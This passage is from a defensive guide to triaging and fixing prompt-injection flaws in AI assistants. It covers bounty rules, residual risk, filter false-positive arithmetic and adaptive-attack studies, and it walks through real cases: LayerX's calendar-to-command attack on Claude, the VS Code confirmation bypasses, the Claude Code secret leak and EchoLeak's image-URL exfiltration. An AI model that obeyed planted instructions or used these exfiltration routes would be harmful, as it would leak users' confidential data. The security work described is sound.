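Their rules on reliability differ more. OpenAI sets a threshold, while Microsoft requires only that the flaw be reproducible on the latest version. A researcher whose attack works three times in ten would therefore depend on Microsoft's staff being willing to try it repeatedly.

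Microsoft's severity guide does not count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability. Yet Microsoft's red team reports that many of its most damaging attacks on agents depended on first learning details of the system's architecture or capabilities, often just by asking for them. A bounty scheme can still reasonably decline to pay for a leaked prompt, because the leak usually harms nobody until someone uses it in another attack. But a company that copied the bounty rules into its own triage policy would discard reports of the kind of information that Microsoft's testers found very useful.

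Bounty payments also don't reliably reflect how dangerous a flaw is. In late 2024 Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in the category that covers prompt injection. Its current Copilot bounty table offers $8,000, while conventional code injection still earns up to $30,000. Microsoft does not explain the reduction. Prompt injections may have turned out to be plentiful, which would lower the price without making any single one less harmful. A researcher who steals data through a prompt injection might earn more under "information disclosure", at up to $12,000, since Microsoft pays the highest award for which a report qualifies. Google pays up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data from its flagship and standard products, according to SecurityWeek, and up to $20,000 for attacks that modify a victim's account or data in a flagship product.

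None of these schemes would help with the furniture company's assistant, because they leave whoever connects another company's model to a mailbox responsible for that connection. OpenAI's programme covers OpenAI's products, and the 2026 rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot exclude agents that a customer has designed or built insecurely.

### Five ways to close a ticket

In the simplest case, the developers fix the flaw, and the application refuses when the test script tries to send the contract to a stranger. Vendors do this regularly. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Atlassian fixed a flaw that let a single crafted link make Rovo leak company data. That same August, the security firm Varonis described a chain of flaws in Microsoft Copilot that leaked sensitive data through malicious links and entries planted in the assistant's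 memory. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Microsoft patched the chain on its own servers, so customers had no update to install.

Other changes only reduce the risk. If the furniture company extends its filter to incoming mail and changes nothing else, the attack might succeed in 1% of attempts instead of 30%. This is a large improvement, but the developers should not mark the ticket as fixed, because the next person to read it would assume that the contract can no longer leak.

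The risk that remains after a change is called residual risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. Under the new rule about recipients, the assistant can still write to known suppliers without approval. An attacker who took over a supplier's mailbox could plant an instruction and receive the contract at an approved address. The head of purchasing might accept this risk, because asking for approval every time would make the assistant nearly useless. To make clear that the risk was accepted and not forgotten, the ticket should then record her name, her reasons, a date to review the decision, and any changes that would prompt an earlier review, such as a new tool.

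Any company whose assistant reads email from strangers will probably have to accept some risk of prompt injection. Ariel Fogel of OWASP told a security conference in June that prompt injection was still an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

A developer can also pass a finding to the model's supplier. In its Copilot rules, Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's model to OpenAI. Anthropic says it has improved its Claude models' resistance to instructions planted in web pages, and that the improvement informed its decision to offer its browser extension to more users. But a supplier improves a model for all its customers and on its own schedule. The furniture company should send the supplier its trace, but the email tool will keep accepting any address until the company's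 own developer changes it.

The last outcome is a dispute, in which the tester and the vendor agree on what happened but not on whether it is a flaw.

### A fix that Anthropic declined to make

On 9 February 2026 the browser security company LayerX published an attack on Claude Desktop Extensions, which are add-ons that connect Anthropic's Claude to other software through MCP. A user can install an extension with one click. It then runs with the user's full privileges on the computer and isn't isolated the way a browser extension is.

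LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a test in which researchers gave Claude one extension that read Google Calendar and another that could run commands on the computer. They added a calendar event whose description asked, in plain language, for code to be downloaded and run. Then they asked Claude to check the latest events and take care of them. Claude downloaded the code and ran it.

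The researchers had not hidden or disguised anything in the event, so there was no clever wording to block. LayerX blamed the path between the two extensions, arguing that calendar text should not reach a program that runs commands until the user has agreed at least once. It counted 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 active users, and gave the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10.0.

Anthropic declined to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, saying that it "falls outside our current threat model". Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that the company describes the feature as a local development tool whose users choose what to install and what to permit. A spokesperson said the attack works only against someone who has intentionally installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic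 advised users to be as careful with these extensions as with other third-party software.

Under CVSS guidance, assessors assume that the vulnerable configuration is already in place, so Anthropic's point about what the user had installed and allowed could not lower LayerX's score. The score measures how severe the vulnerability is for someone with this set-up, so it does not settle Anthropic's argument about who is responsible for the set-up.

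Outside experts were divided. CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) quotes Roy Ben Alta, who runs an AI company and used to work at Meta, as saying that agents exist to chain actions together and that businesses should control which extensions their staff install. He also thought Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries. Steven Eric Fisher, a former head of cybersecurity at Walmart, said vendors could only improvise because there was no common standard for what an agent may do. Rock Lambros, who runs a security firm, did not accept that the danger simply came with agents, because Anthropic had already built isolation for Claude Code, its programming tool.

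Roy Paz of LayerX said that Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet (another browser with a built-in agent) all asked for permission before going beyond the user's explicit instructions. He thought a fix would take weeks and require a full redesign. LayerX sells browser security, so it benefits from alarm about products like this one, but Anthropic did not dispute the facts of the attack.

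Anthropic's argument is strongest for a programmer who set up each extension and understands what it can do. It seems weaker for someone who installed two of them with a click each. That person agreed to let a program run commands, but may never have considered that a stranger's calendar invitation could supply them. Anthropic's position is not unusual, though. Microsoft's bounty rules also exclude vulnerabilities that result from a user's configuration, so a similar report might have failed there too.

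When a vendor declines to fix a flaw, its customers have to manage the risk themselves. LayerX advised keeping such connectors off any computer where security matters. A company that needs both extensions could at least install them on separate machines, so that neither machine can both read the calendar and run commands.

### How many serious findings get fixed, and how fast?

The best public figures come from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, in which testers attack a customer's systems at the customer's request. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), produced with Cobalt, analyses more than 16,500 of these tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years and includes a survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners.

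Testers rated 32% of their findings in AI and LLM applications as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Customers had fixed 38% of the high-risk AI findings, up from 21% a year earlier but the lowest share for any type of test.

That 38% is not directly comparable with the report's 86%, which is the share of high-risk findings that the typical organisation fixes. The 38% is calculated across a pool of findings, so a few customers with many neglected faults can lower it without affecting the figure for the typical organisation. The report's overall rate of 52% is also a poor comparison, because it includes minor findings that organisations may never have planned to fix.

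The previous year's edition, Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, allows a fairer comparison. Customers had fixed 69% of serious findings overall but 21% of those in generative AI applications, a roughly threefold difference. The gap may have narrowed since, as the fix rate for generative AI applications has risen to 38%.

Part of the gap may exist because companies have been testing AI applications for less time than other software, so more of the AI findings may be recent and still waiting for repair. The AI figures also cover every kind of flaw, and the fix rate for prompt injection alone could be higher or lower. Still, a low rate would make sense where the repair means redesigning the product, or where the flaw lies in a model the team rents.

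The published figures for fix times cover all software together. According to Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026), the median organisation takes 39 days to resolve high-risk findings, while many aim for seven. The best performers fix half of their high-risk findings within 10 days, and the slowest tenth take 249. AI findings probably take longer if their fix times follow the same pattern as their fix rate, but Cobalt's headline figures do not include a separate time for them.

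Cobalt has an obvious interest in these results because it sells continuous testing programmes. The report finds that organisations with such programmes are 4.5 times as likely to resolve critical findings within three days as those that test occasionally or for compliance, but that may be because they already cared about security and had engineers to spare. The sample also leaves out organisations that never paid for a test, and their record could well be worse.

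In the Cobalt survey, 57% of senior executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for repairs, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. An executive who believes repairs are on schedule has little reason to free up a developer for the email tool, so the timber contract can stay exposed for months while the ticket remains open.

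## What can changes to the system prompt and filters fix?

Until the lasting fix for the timber-contract ticket is ready, the developers can reword the system prompt in an afternoon and probably have a filter running within days. Neither measure changes the email tool, so these measures can only make the model less likely to email the contract to a stranger.

### Clearer rules in the system prompt

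The developer might add instructions to the system prompt telling the model to treat emails and documents as material to report on, to ignore any instructions inside them, and to send mail only when Priya asks for it. Some developers also rank the sources, with the system prompt at the top and retrieved text at the bottom. Others use sandwiching, which means repeating the user's request or the security rules after the untrusted text, so that the untrusted text doesn't come last.

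Telling a model to ignore planted instructions has worked poorly on its own. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, generated 1,000 documents with planted instructions to reply with a single keyword, then asked OpenAI models to summarise them. Telling the model to take no instructions from the document made almost no difference with GPT-3.5 Turbo and only partly helped with an older model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that a model obeyed a planted instruction in 20 of 144 samples without a defensive rule and in 18 of 144 with one. That model was tiny by current standards, so the result may not apply to the large models behind most products.

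The position of a defensive instruction in the prompt can matter a good deal. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) described prompt injection to Gemini 1.5 Flash and added examples of right and wrong responses. One example of each in the system prompt reduced an attack's success rate from 98.4% to 89.6%. A single example of a right response, placed after the retrieved email, reduced it to 19.8%. But the late placement also lowered the quality score of ordinary summaries from 0.29 to between 0.12 and 0.20.

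These additions need little extra compute. In Google's tests, the description took 88 tokens and each example another 100 to 200. A bigger worry is that a rule broad enough to stop theft can also block legitimate requests. The team got its best results with wording that prohibited the model from exposing the user's private information. Under that rule, the assistant might refuse when Priya asks it to send her passport number to a travel agent.

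### Marking the text that strangers wrote

Hines and colleagues proposed spotlighting, in which the application's code alters untrusted text before the model receives it and the system prompt explains the alteration. The developer therefore edits both the prompt and the code that assembles it. The table shows what each of the three forms of spotlighting does to a harmless line of email. The success rates are for GPT-3.5 Turbo summarising documents.

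| Form | What the model receives | Attack success | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<< Your delivery is delayed >>` | About half the undefended rate | An attacker who learns the markers can type them too |
| Datamarking | `Your^delivery^is^delayed` | 3.1%, down from about 50% | Text without spaces escapes a marker that replaces spaces |
| Encoding (here base64) | `WW91ciBkZWxpdmVyeSBpcyBkZWxheWVk` | 0.0% | Weaker models decode it badly |

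Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting for the reason in the table, and suggest that datamarking use a new random marker for every call. Five characters drawn from a set of 20 give 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible markers, so a marker revealed by a leaked prompt would be of little use against later calls. Datamarking did not lower scores on four standard language tests. Encoding badly hurt GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores but had little effect on GPT-4's, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

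The attacks in this experiment were crude, and nobody had revised them to get past the markings. Shi and colleagues later tried a version of the markings that inserts a special token every eight characters, which roughly doubles the length of the untrusted text, typically adding 100 to 200 tokens. They concluded that it works mainly by breaking up the attacker's words, and would probably do little in Chinese or Japanese, where one character can carry a whole word's meaning.

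Developers need not build spotlighting themselves. Microsoft offers it as part of Prompt Shields, its service for detecting injections.

### Input filters and the cost of false alarms

An input filter checks text before the model acts on it. The simplest filters look for forbidden phrases. Most modern ones are classifiers, small models trained on past attacks, which give each text a score. The developer decides which text the filter checks, what score triggers an alarm and what the application does then. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gives an example in which the application logs content with a score up to 0.33, warns the user for scores up to 0.66 and blocks anything higher.

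A classifier adds the price of one more call, usually to a cheap model. It need not add much delay, because it can run alongside the main model as long as the application waits for the classifier's result before running any tools. False positives are usually a bigger problem than the price or the delay.

Suppose a large company uses the same assistant as Priya, and its filter checks 100,000 messages a day, ten of which are attacks. The filter detects 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate messages.

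- Attacks caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 on average
- Legitimate messages blocked: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 999.9) ≈ 0.94%

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If someone spends a minute on each, checking them takes nearly 17 hours a day, and a tired reviewer may well release the attacks along with the legitimate messages. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly block only about one legitimate message in 10,500.

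A 1% false-positive rate is realistic for a jailbreak filter. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service.

The developer can raise the threshold so that only higher scores trigger a block. This spares legitimate messages but lets more attacks through. With invented but plausible rates, the trade looks like this:

| Threshold | Attacks detected | Legitimate messages wrongly blocked | Attacks missed per day | Legitimate messages blocked per day | Alarms that are real |
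|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 0.1 | About 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 0.5 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 3 | About 100 | 6.5% |

The right row depends on the product. A company might choose the high threshold if a missed attack can only spoil a summary, and the low one if the assistant can move money. It could also use the low threshold for warnings and the high one for blocking.

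A filter's default settings are not always sensible. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested small, fast classifiers on 150 known attacks and 150 harmless requests. At the default threshold of 0.5, one of the smallest missed 89% of the attacks. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, three of the five larger classifiers detected between 96% and 99% of them. In one set-up, the filter sometimes reached its output limit before giving a verdict, and the software treated the unfinished answer as harmless, which cut detection to 55%. A developer can prevent this by flagging unfinished answers as possible attacks.

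None of the larger classifiers flagged any of the 150 harmless requests at the default threshold, but their actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%. At the large company, that rate would mean 2,400 harmless messages blocked a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need to test about 3,700 harmless messages without a false alarm. It has plenty of ordinary mail for this test, if its privacy rules allow that use.

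Thresholds also become less reliable as attackers change their methods. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that detectors with a fixed threshold could give new kinds of attack very low scores, marking them as almost certainly harmless. GovTech's example scheme would only log such an attack, without a warning. Overall accuracy figures can hide the problem because legitimate messages vastly outnumber attacks. When the researchers ran the missed injections against live models, they found that the detectors had let through most of the attacks that worked.

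### Checking what comes out

An output filter checks the model's reply or proposed tool call before anything leaves the application. The developer supplies a list of strings or patterns, or trains a classifier. A fixed list takes almost no time to check, but it may wrongly block a reply that repeats a harmless phrase from the list.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in a system prompt and tried to extract them. They used an adaptive attacker, a program that revised its attacks according to how the defended application responded. It sent ten attacks per round and developed the most successful ones further. After 25 rounds, none of the added defences had failed completely. With up to 500 rounds, the attacker caused a severe leak despite every defence that relied on a model. The input screen failed after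 39 rounds, security rules after 49, delimiters after 84, ranked priorities after 247 and sandwiching after 277.

The output filter blocked any reply that contained text from the system prompt, and the researchers counted no leaks in 15,000 attacks, some of them with the other defences also in place. They counted a leak only when a reply contained an exact copy of a secret or a run of words from the prompt, ignoring capitalisation. A secret with a space between each letter would have passed the filter and gone uncounted, so the experiment shows only that a fixed filter stops exact copies.

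This kind of filter works well for an access key, which is useless to a thief unless every character is right. It works much less well for the timber contract, because an attacker could ask for the prices in a new table or another language. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of prompts where possible, which is safer than filtering them. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such defences.

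The prompt defences still helped somewhat. With all of them combined and the output filter removed, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked fragments of the instructions, and none leaked more.

### A second model as judge

A judge is another model, or another call to the same one, that decides whether a text or a proposed action looks like the result of an injection. The developer writes the judge's instructions and chooses what to show it. When Shi and colleagues used Gemini as a judge, its detection rate ranged from 22.8% to 81.6%, depending on which of three descriptions of prompt injection they used.

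One of their judges saw the retrieved text along with the model's response. In an early test on spam emails without attacks, this judge wrongly flagged 31% with one version of Gemini and 82% with another. The team had used a classifier built to detect offensive or dangerous content, and thought the classifier was probably reacting to the spam itself.

A different judge was given only the user's request and the proposed tool call. If Priya asks for a summary and the model proposes sending an email, the judge can detect the mismatch without seeing the attacker's message. This makes the judge much harder to attack, because an attacker can influence it only through words that the first model copies into the tool call.

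Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a dilemma in choosing a judge. A small judge is quick but may fail to decode an attack hidden in a puzzle or role-play that the main model can follow. A judge as capable as the main model makes every request slower and more expensive. If the judge assesses the finished response, it can't start until the main model is done, so its delay is added to the main model's.

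The furniture company could reduce this problem by calling the judge only before sending an email. Suppose 2,000 of the large company's 100,000 daily messages lead to an outgoing email. A judge with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly hold up about 20 emails a day instead of 1,000 messages. It would also cost one-fiftieth as much as judging every message.

### When the attacker adapts

An attacker can get past a filter that catches 95% of attacks by trying repeatedly. If someone sends 20 differently worded emails and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An attacker who learns from each failure can improve on those odds, though an email that gets through must still get the model to act.

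*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. The researchers chose an attack to suit each defence. Against most of the prompt-injection defences, they used one language model to propose injections and another to score the results, and the best attempts guided the next round. They allowed up to 800 attempts per scenario.

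The table gives their results for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success means the attacker achieved a scenario's goal at least once. The fixed attack is the standard one supplied with the benchmark.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
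| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON (runs the model twice and compares tool calls) | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting barely slowed the attacker, who typically needed 14 attempts instead of 13. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it, and Priya would probably stop using an assistant like that.

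The results varied more with other models. On GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without an added defence and in 47% with spotlighting. The researchers thought a larger budget would raise the success rate against this model too.

In a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, people defeated every challenge. Contestants and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69%.

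These attackers had advantages that a stranger emailing Priya would not have. The automated search could see the filter's score after each attempt, and the contestants could watch the agent work. A stranger normally sees nothing unless the attack succeeds. But three of the four filters are not proprietary, so an attacker who guesses which one the company uses can practise on their own copy.

In Google's experiment, Shi and colleagues tested defences against an attacker who knew about them. In each test conversation, the user mentioned a passport number and then asked Gemini 2.0 to summarise a calendar invitation. The invitation contained a planted instruction to write the number into the shared event, where the attacker could read it. The researchers used three automated methods to develop attacks, first against the undefended model and then against each defence. They then tried the attacks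 on conversations they had not used during development. The table shows the share of these conversations in which the best attack obtained the passport number.

| Defence | Attack developed without the defence | Attack developed against it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Another model paraphrases the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
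| Warning after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for improbable strings of words | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Same model checks for an injection | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Judge that sees the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Judge that sees only the request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

For two of the defences, the adapted attack did worse than the original. The researchers suspect that the defended model's feedback was too poor for their attack program to identify which changes were helping. An attacker can use whichever version works better, so each defence should be rated by its higher failure rate. For the judge that saw the retrieved text, that rate is 68.2% of conversations, not 14.8%.

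The warning and the judge that was given only the request and the response held up much better. But the attack in this test was easy to recognise, because Priya would rarely want a meeting changed when she asks for a summary. Shi and colleagues warn that both defences are probably too closely tailored to this simple scenario. If Priya asked the assistant to forward her work emails to another account and a planted instruction changed the address, the judge might not flag the tool call.

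Changing the model can also undo a defence. With Spotlighting in place, the best attack succeeded 3% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 75.2% of the time on Gemini 2.0. In both cases, the attacks were developed against an undefended model. The Gemini 1.5 Flash test used email instead of a calendar, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers recommend retesting defences on every new version. A company that rents its model may need to do this whenever the supplier updates it.

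### What has changed in 2026

Some models are now much harder to attack even without added defences. Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5, and none succeeded in more than 6.2% of scenarios. In earlier tests by Nasr and colleagues, attacks got past spotlighting and sandwiching at least 95% of the time. The attackers and budgets differed, so the comparison shows a large change but not its exact size.

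Some current models are less resistant. In the same study, the main attack succeeded in more than 70% of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, an openly available model. A model can also be more vulnerable to one technique than its average suggests. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google report in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker concentrated on imitating the structure of a conversation.

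Switching to a more resistant model may therefore help the furniture company more than spending another week rewording the system prompt. Each request may cost more, and the developers would have to check that the assistant still does its ordinary work.

The gains from added defences are less clear. ASPIRE, another 2026 testing system that Damianakis and Psounis discuss, counts the different vulnerabilities an attacker can find. MELON removed 18.8% of them, PIGuard 12.5% and spotlighting 7.3%, but none of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

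A resistant model and a good prompt can work better together than either does alone. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks, but one adaptive method still succeeded in 94.6% of the calendar conversations. Adding the warning after the retrieved text cut the success rate to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% when the warning was used with the older model. It may therefore be worth retesting old techniques when the model changes.

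### Patching one bypass or rebuilding the filter

When testers get past a filter, the developer can train the filter to detect that attack or change how the filter works. Anthropic's account of its work with the US and UK government testers includes an example of each.

The testers found that they could get content past an early classifier entirely by annotating it with certain false assurances, a weakness Anthropic then patched. The testers also created a universal jailbreak by encoding harmful exchanges in a way that evaded the usual detection methods. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address that whole class of weakness instead of fixing only the one attack.

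The furniture company has a similar choice about the fake delivery notice. It could add the message to the filter's list of known attacks, which takes minutes and stops exact copies. The filter missed the message because it had never checked retrieved mail, so the broader repair is to check everything the model receives, including attachments and hidden text, after converting it into the form the model will see. This takes longer and would probably change the false-positive rate, so the team would have to set the threshold again.

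A patch is reasonable when a flaw is isolated or when the team needs protection while it builds a better fix. If the next two reported attacks get past the filter in similar ways, the team is probably patching individual cases of a larger problem.

Anthropic does not publish success rates from before and after the rebuild, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped. Anthropic also says the testers recently used an automated system to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one, and that it is using the result to improve its safeguards.

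### How far to rely on them

Prompt changes and filters are worthwhile because most attackers will not make 800 attempts against one company. Many will send the same message to thousands of addresses, and a filter trained on known attacks can stop many of those messages. Nasr and colleagues defeated every filter they tried but still call detectors useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Developers can also add prompt changes and filters without redesigning the product.

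Microsoft (2025) uses hardened system prompts, spotlighting and Prompt Shields, and describes all three as probabilistic, meaning they make an attack less likely to succeed but may not stop every one. It designs its systems assuming that some injections will get through, and limits the harm by other means, such as permissions and blocks on known ways of sending data out. Microsoft sells Prompt Shields, which makes its acknowledgment of the product's limits somewhat more credible.

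Red Hat compares these filters to web application firewalls, which block known attacks on websites. Such a firewall can protect an old website that nobody can repair, but it does not make the website secure. The comparison seems fair, though it may suggest that filters are more valuable than Red Hat intends, since many companies run these firewalls for years and find them useful.

A filter can make a repair look less urgent. Once the timber attack rarely works, the head of purchasing may see little reason to pay for an approval screen. The developer should therefore note on the ticket both the new success rate and how hard the testers tried to get past the filter.

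## Which changes to code and permissions still hold when the model is fooled?

With a filter running and a reworded system prompt, the fake delivery notice now fails most of the time. The developers still have to keep the timber contract inside the company when the notice works. They assume an attacker has fooled the model and can dictate every tool call it returns. Then, for each tool, they work out what the application would do with the worst possible call.

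Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, turn this assumption into a design rule. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The rule also covers what the agent writes, because a reply can leak data through a link or mislead the next program that reads it.

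When the email tool's code restricts recipients to a list of approved addresses, an attacker can't get around the restriction by rewording the planted email. The restriction can still fail if the code has a bug or the attacker can change the list, and both have happened in real products.

### Fewer tools and narrower permissions

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise that an agent should never have more access than its user, and should have less wherever possible. In the timber case, even Priya's own rights were too broad for the task, because summarizing her unread mail doesn't require access to purchasing documents.

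The application could therefore choose the tools for each request. Before fetching any mail, the model lists the tools it will need, and the code disables the rest. For a summary, the list would contain only the mailbox. The planted instruction could still cause the model to request the contract, but the code would block the call. When Priya asks the assistant to check a price against a contract, the list would include document search but not sending.

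Even a short list of permitted tools can be unsafe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that may only search for files and move them. An injection could still make it find confidential files and put them on a public network drive. Individual tools can also do more than their names suggest. The standard `find` command can run another program on every file it finds, so the researchers recommend replacing it with a tool that only searches. The furniture company could replace its sending tool with one that saves a draft, and Priya would then send each message with a click.

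Passwords and access keys need strict limits too. Microsoft (2026) recommends giving each automated job its own key, with only the permissions that job needs. It also recommends alerts for when someone uses a key from a new address or for a new purpose. A thief can then do less with a stolen key, and the owner is more likely to notice the theft.

Microsoft also recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an automated job never combines untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. This resembles simonw's lethal trifecta, but it also covers damage that involves no theft, such as deleting files. Priya's assistant breaks the rule. The company could split it into one part that reads mail but cannot send it, and another that sends mail but works only from what Priya types. This would be safer, but the assistant would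 be much less useful because Priya would have to copy details from a supplier's email into her request for a reply.

### Three ways past a confirmation in VS Code

GitHub's 2025 assessment of the VS Code assistant shows how such limits can fail. The editor asked for confirmation before sensitive actions but ran some tools, such as file reading, automatically, because approving every call would be tedious. The researcher tried to make the model do something malicious without triggering a confirmation. GitHub describes three faults that let him succeed, including the address check discussed earlier.

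| Part of the editor | Ordinary software fault | What an injection could do | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-fetching tool | The code compared addresses with text patterns instead of parsing them | Send an access token to an outside site | A rule separate from the trusted-site list, and a confirmation for every new address |
| Built-in browser | A tool meant for testing local sites also opened outside ones without asking | Send the same token by another route | A confirmation for every new address |
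| File-editing tool | Edits took effect before the user reviewed them | Change a settings file and run a program | No edits outside the project folder, and a confirmation for sensitive files |

Fixing only the address check would have left the token exposed, because it could still be sent out through the browser. A developer who blocks one route should therefore list every tool that can contact outside systems, including tools built for other purposes.

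The editing fault is less obvious. The user saw buttons to keep or undo each change, but the editor had already saved the file, so "keep" did nothing. VS Code reloads some settings as soon as they change, and one of those settings can hold a command that starts an MCP server. In the demonstration, the agent edited that setting and a calculator opened before the researcher could review the change, but an attacker could have run a harmful program the same way.

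An agent should not be able to edit the file that holds its own restrictions. Two outside researchers reported the same underlying problem, in which the agent could edit that file. One of them, Johann Rehberger, used it to switch on automatic approval for the agent's tools, so the injection turned off the confirmations that were supposed to contain it.

The VS Code team had deliberately let the agent save edits immediately, because it works through many files step by step. The team kept this feature but stopped the agent from editing files outside the project. When GitHub published its account, the extra confirmation for sensitive files was available only in the editor's preview version. The models remained easy to fool. Even Claude Sonnet 4, which seemed the best trained against these attacks, reliably followed planted instructions once the researcher had found a suitable wording. Newer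 models may do better, but the three repairs do not depend on that.

### Sandboxes, and a tool left outside one

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can reach only the files and connections someone has put there. GitHub suggests running the VS Code assistant in a container (a walled-off part of the computer) or on a separate virtual machine in the cloud. If an injection makes the assistant run a malicious command, it affects the sandbox and not the developer's laptop.

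How much a container protects depends on what is inside it. An access token in the container is as easy to steal as one on the laptop, unless the container also blocks outside connections. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that writes Python programs to analyse a database. A sandbox stops those programs from damaging other systems, but the agent can still reveal confidential records in its charts and answers.

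Every tool also has to run inside the sandbox. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can run as part of a GitHub workflow, an automated job that starts when someone posts a bug report or proposes a code change. Anthropic knew that strangers could write those reports, so for workflows that outsiders could trigger, it removed secrets from the environment of the tool that runs commands and supported a sandbox for that tool. But the tool that reads files ran inside the main program, which still had the secrets in memory.

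Microsoft showed that a planted instruction could make the agent read a system file listing those secrets, including the key used to bill the customer for Claude. Claude normally refuses to print a key, and GitHub hides text that looks like one, but the researchers got past both protections by presenting the task as a compliance review and having the model alter the key before printing it.

The ordinary fault was that two tools could reach the same secrets and Anthropic had isolated only one. Microsoft reported it on 29 April 2026, and on 5 May Anthropic released a version in which the reading tool refuses to open several system files. This quick fix closes the reported route, but blocking particular files is narrower than isolation because a secret in some other file may remain readable. Microsoft notes that the key would not have been there if the reading tool had run in the same isolated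 environment as the command tool.

The researchers first had an AI model attack the agent from the outside for an hour, without success. They found the gap after giving the model the agent's code and directing its search. A developer with the design documents could probably have found it sooner by listing where each tool runs and which secrets are present there.

### Limits on where data can go

Without the email tool, Priya's assistant could still leak data through images and links. When a chat window displays an image from an attacker's server, the browser automatically requests the image's address, which can contain stolen text. The attacker then reads the text in the server's logs. A link works the same way, except that the user has to click on it. Willison (2025) had seen leaks of this general kind in a dozen products.

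Developers can remove outside links and images from replies. They can also set a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images for the page. Microsoft 365 Copilot had both protections, plus a filter for planted instructions, when the security firm Aim Labs got past all three with an attack it called EchoLeak. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe the attack as a way to steal data remotely with a single crafted email.

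Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the finders' account:

1. The filter let the email through because its instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.
2. The user later asked Copilot about an ordinary work topic, and Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material.
3. The model wrote a reply containing a picture whose address included some of that material. Copilot's code should have removed the picture, but it recognised only the usual way of writing such an address and missed a less common one.
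4. The browser would load pictures only from approved sites. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch a page from any other site on request, so the browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the data to the attacker.

Two ordinary faults made the injection harmful. The code that removed links missed some link formats that the chat window would display, and an approved site relayed requests to unapproved ones. That site was a Teams service that produced link previews, according to SC Media. Someone reviewing the list of approved sites would have seen a Microsoft address and had little reason to question it.

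Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Aim Labs sold protection against such attacks, but its technical account is detailed enough for other developers to learn from.
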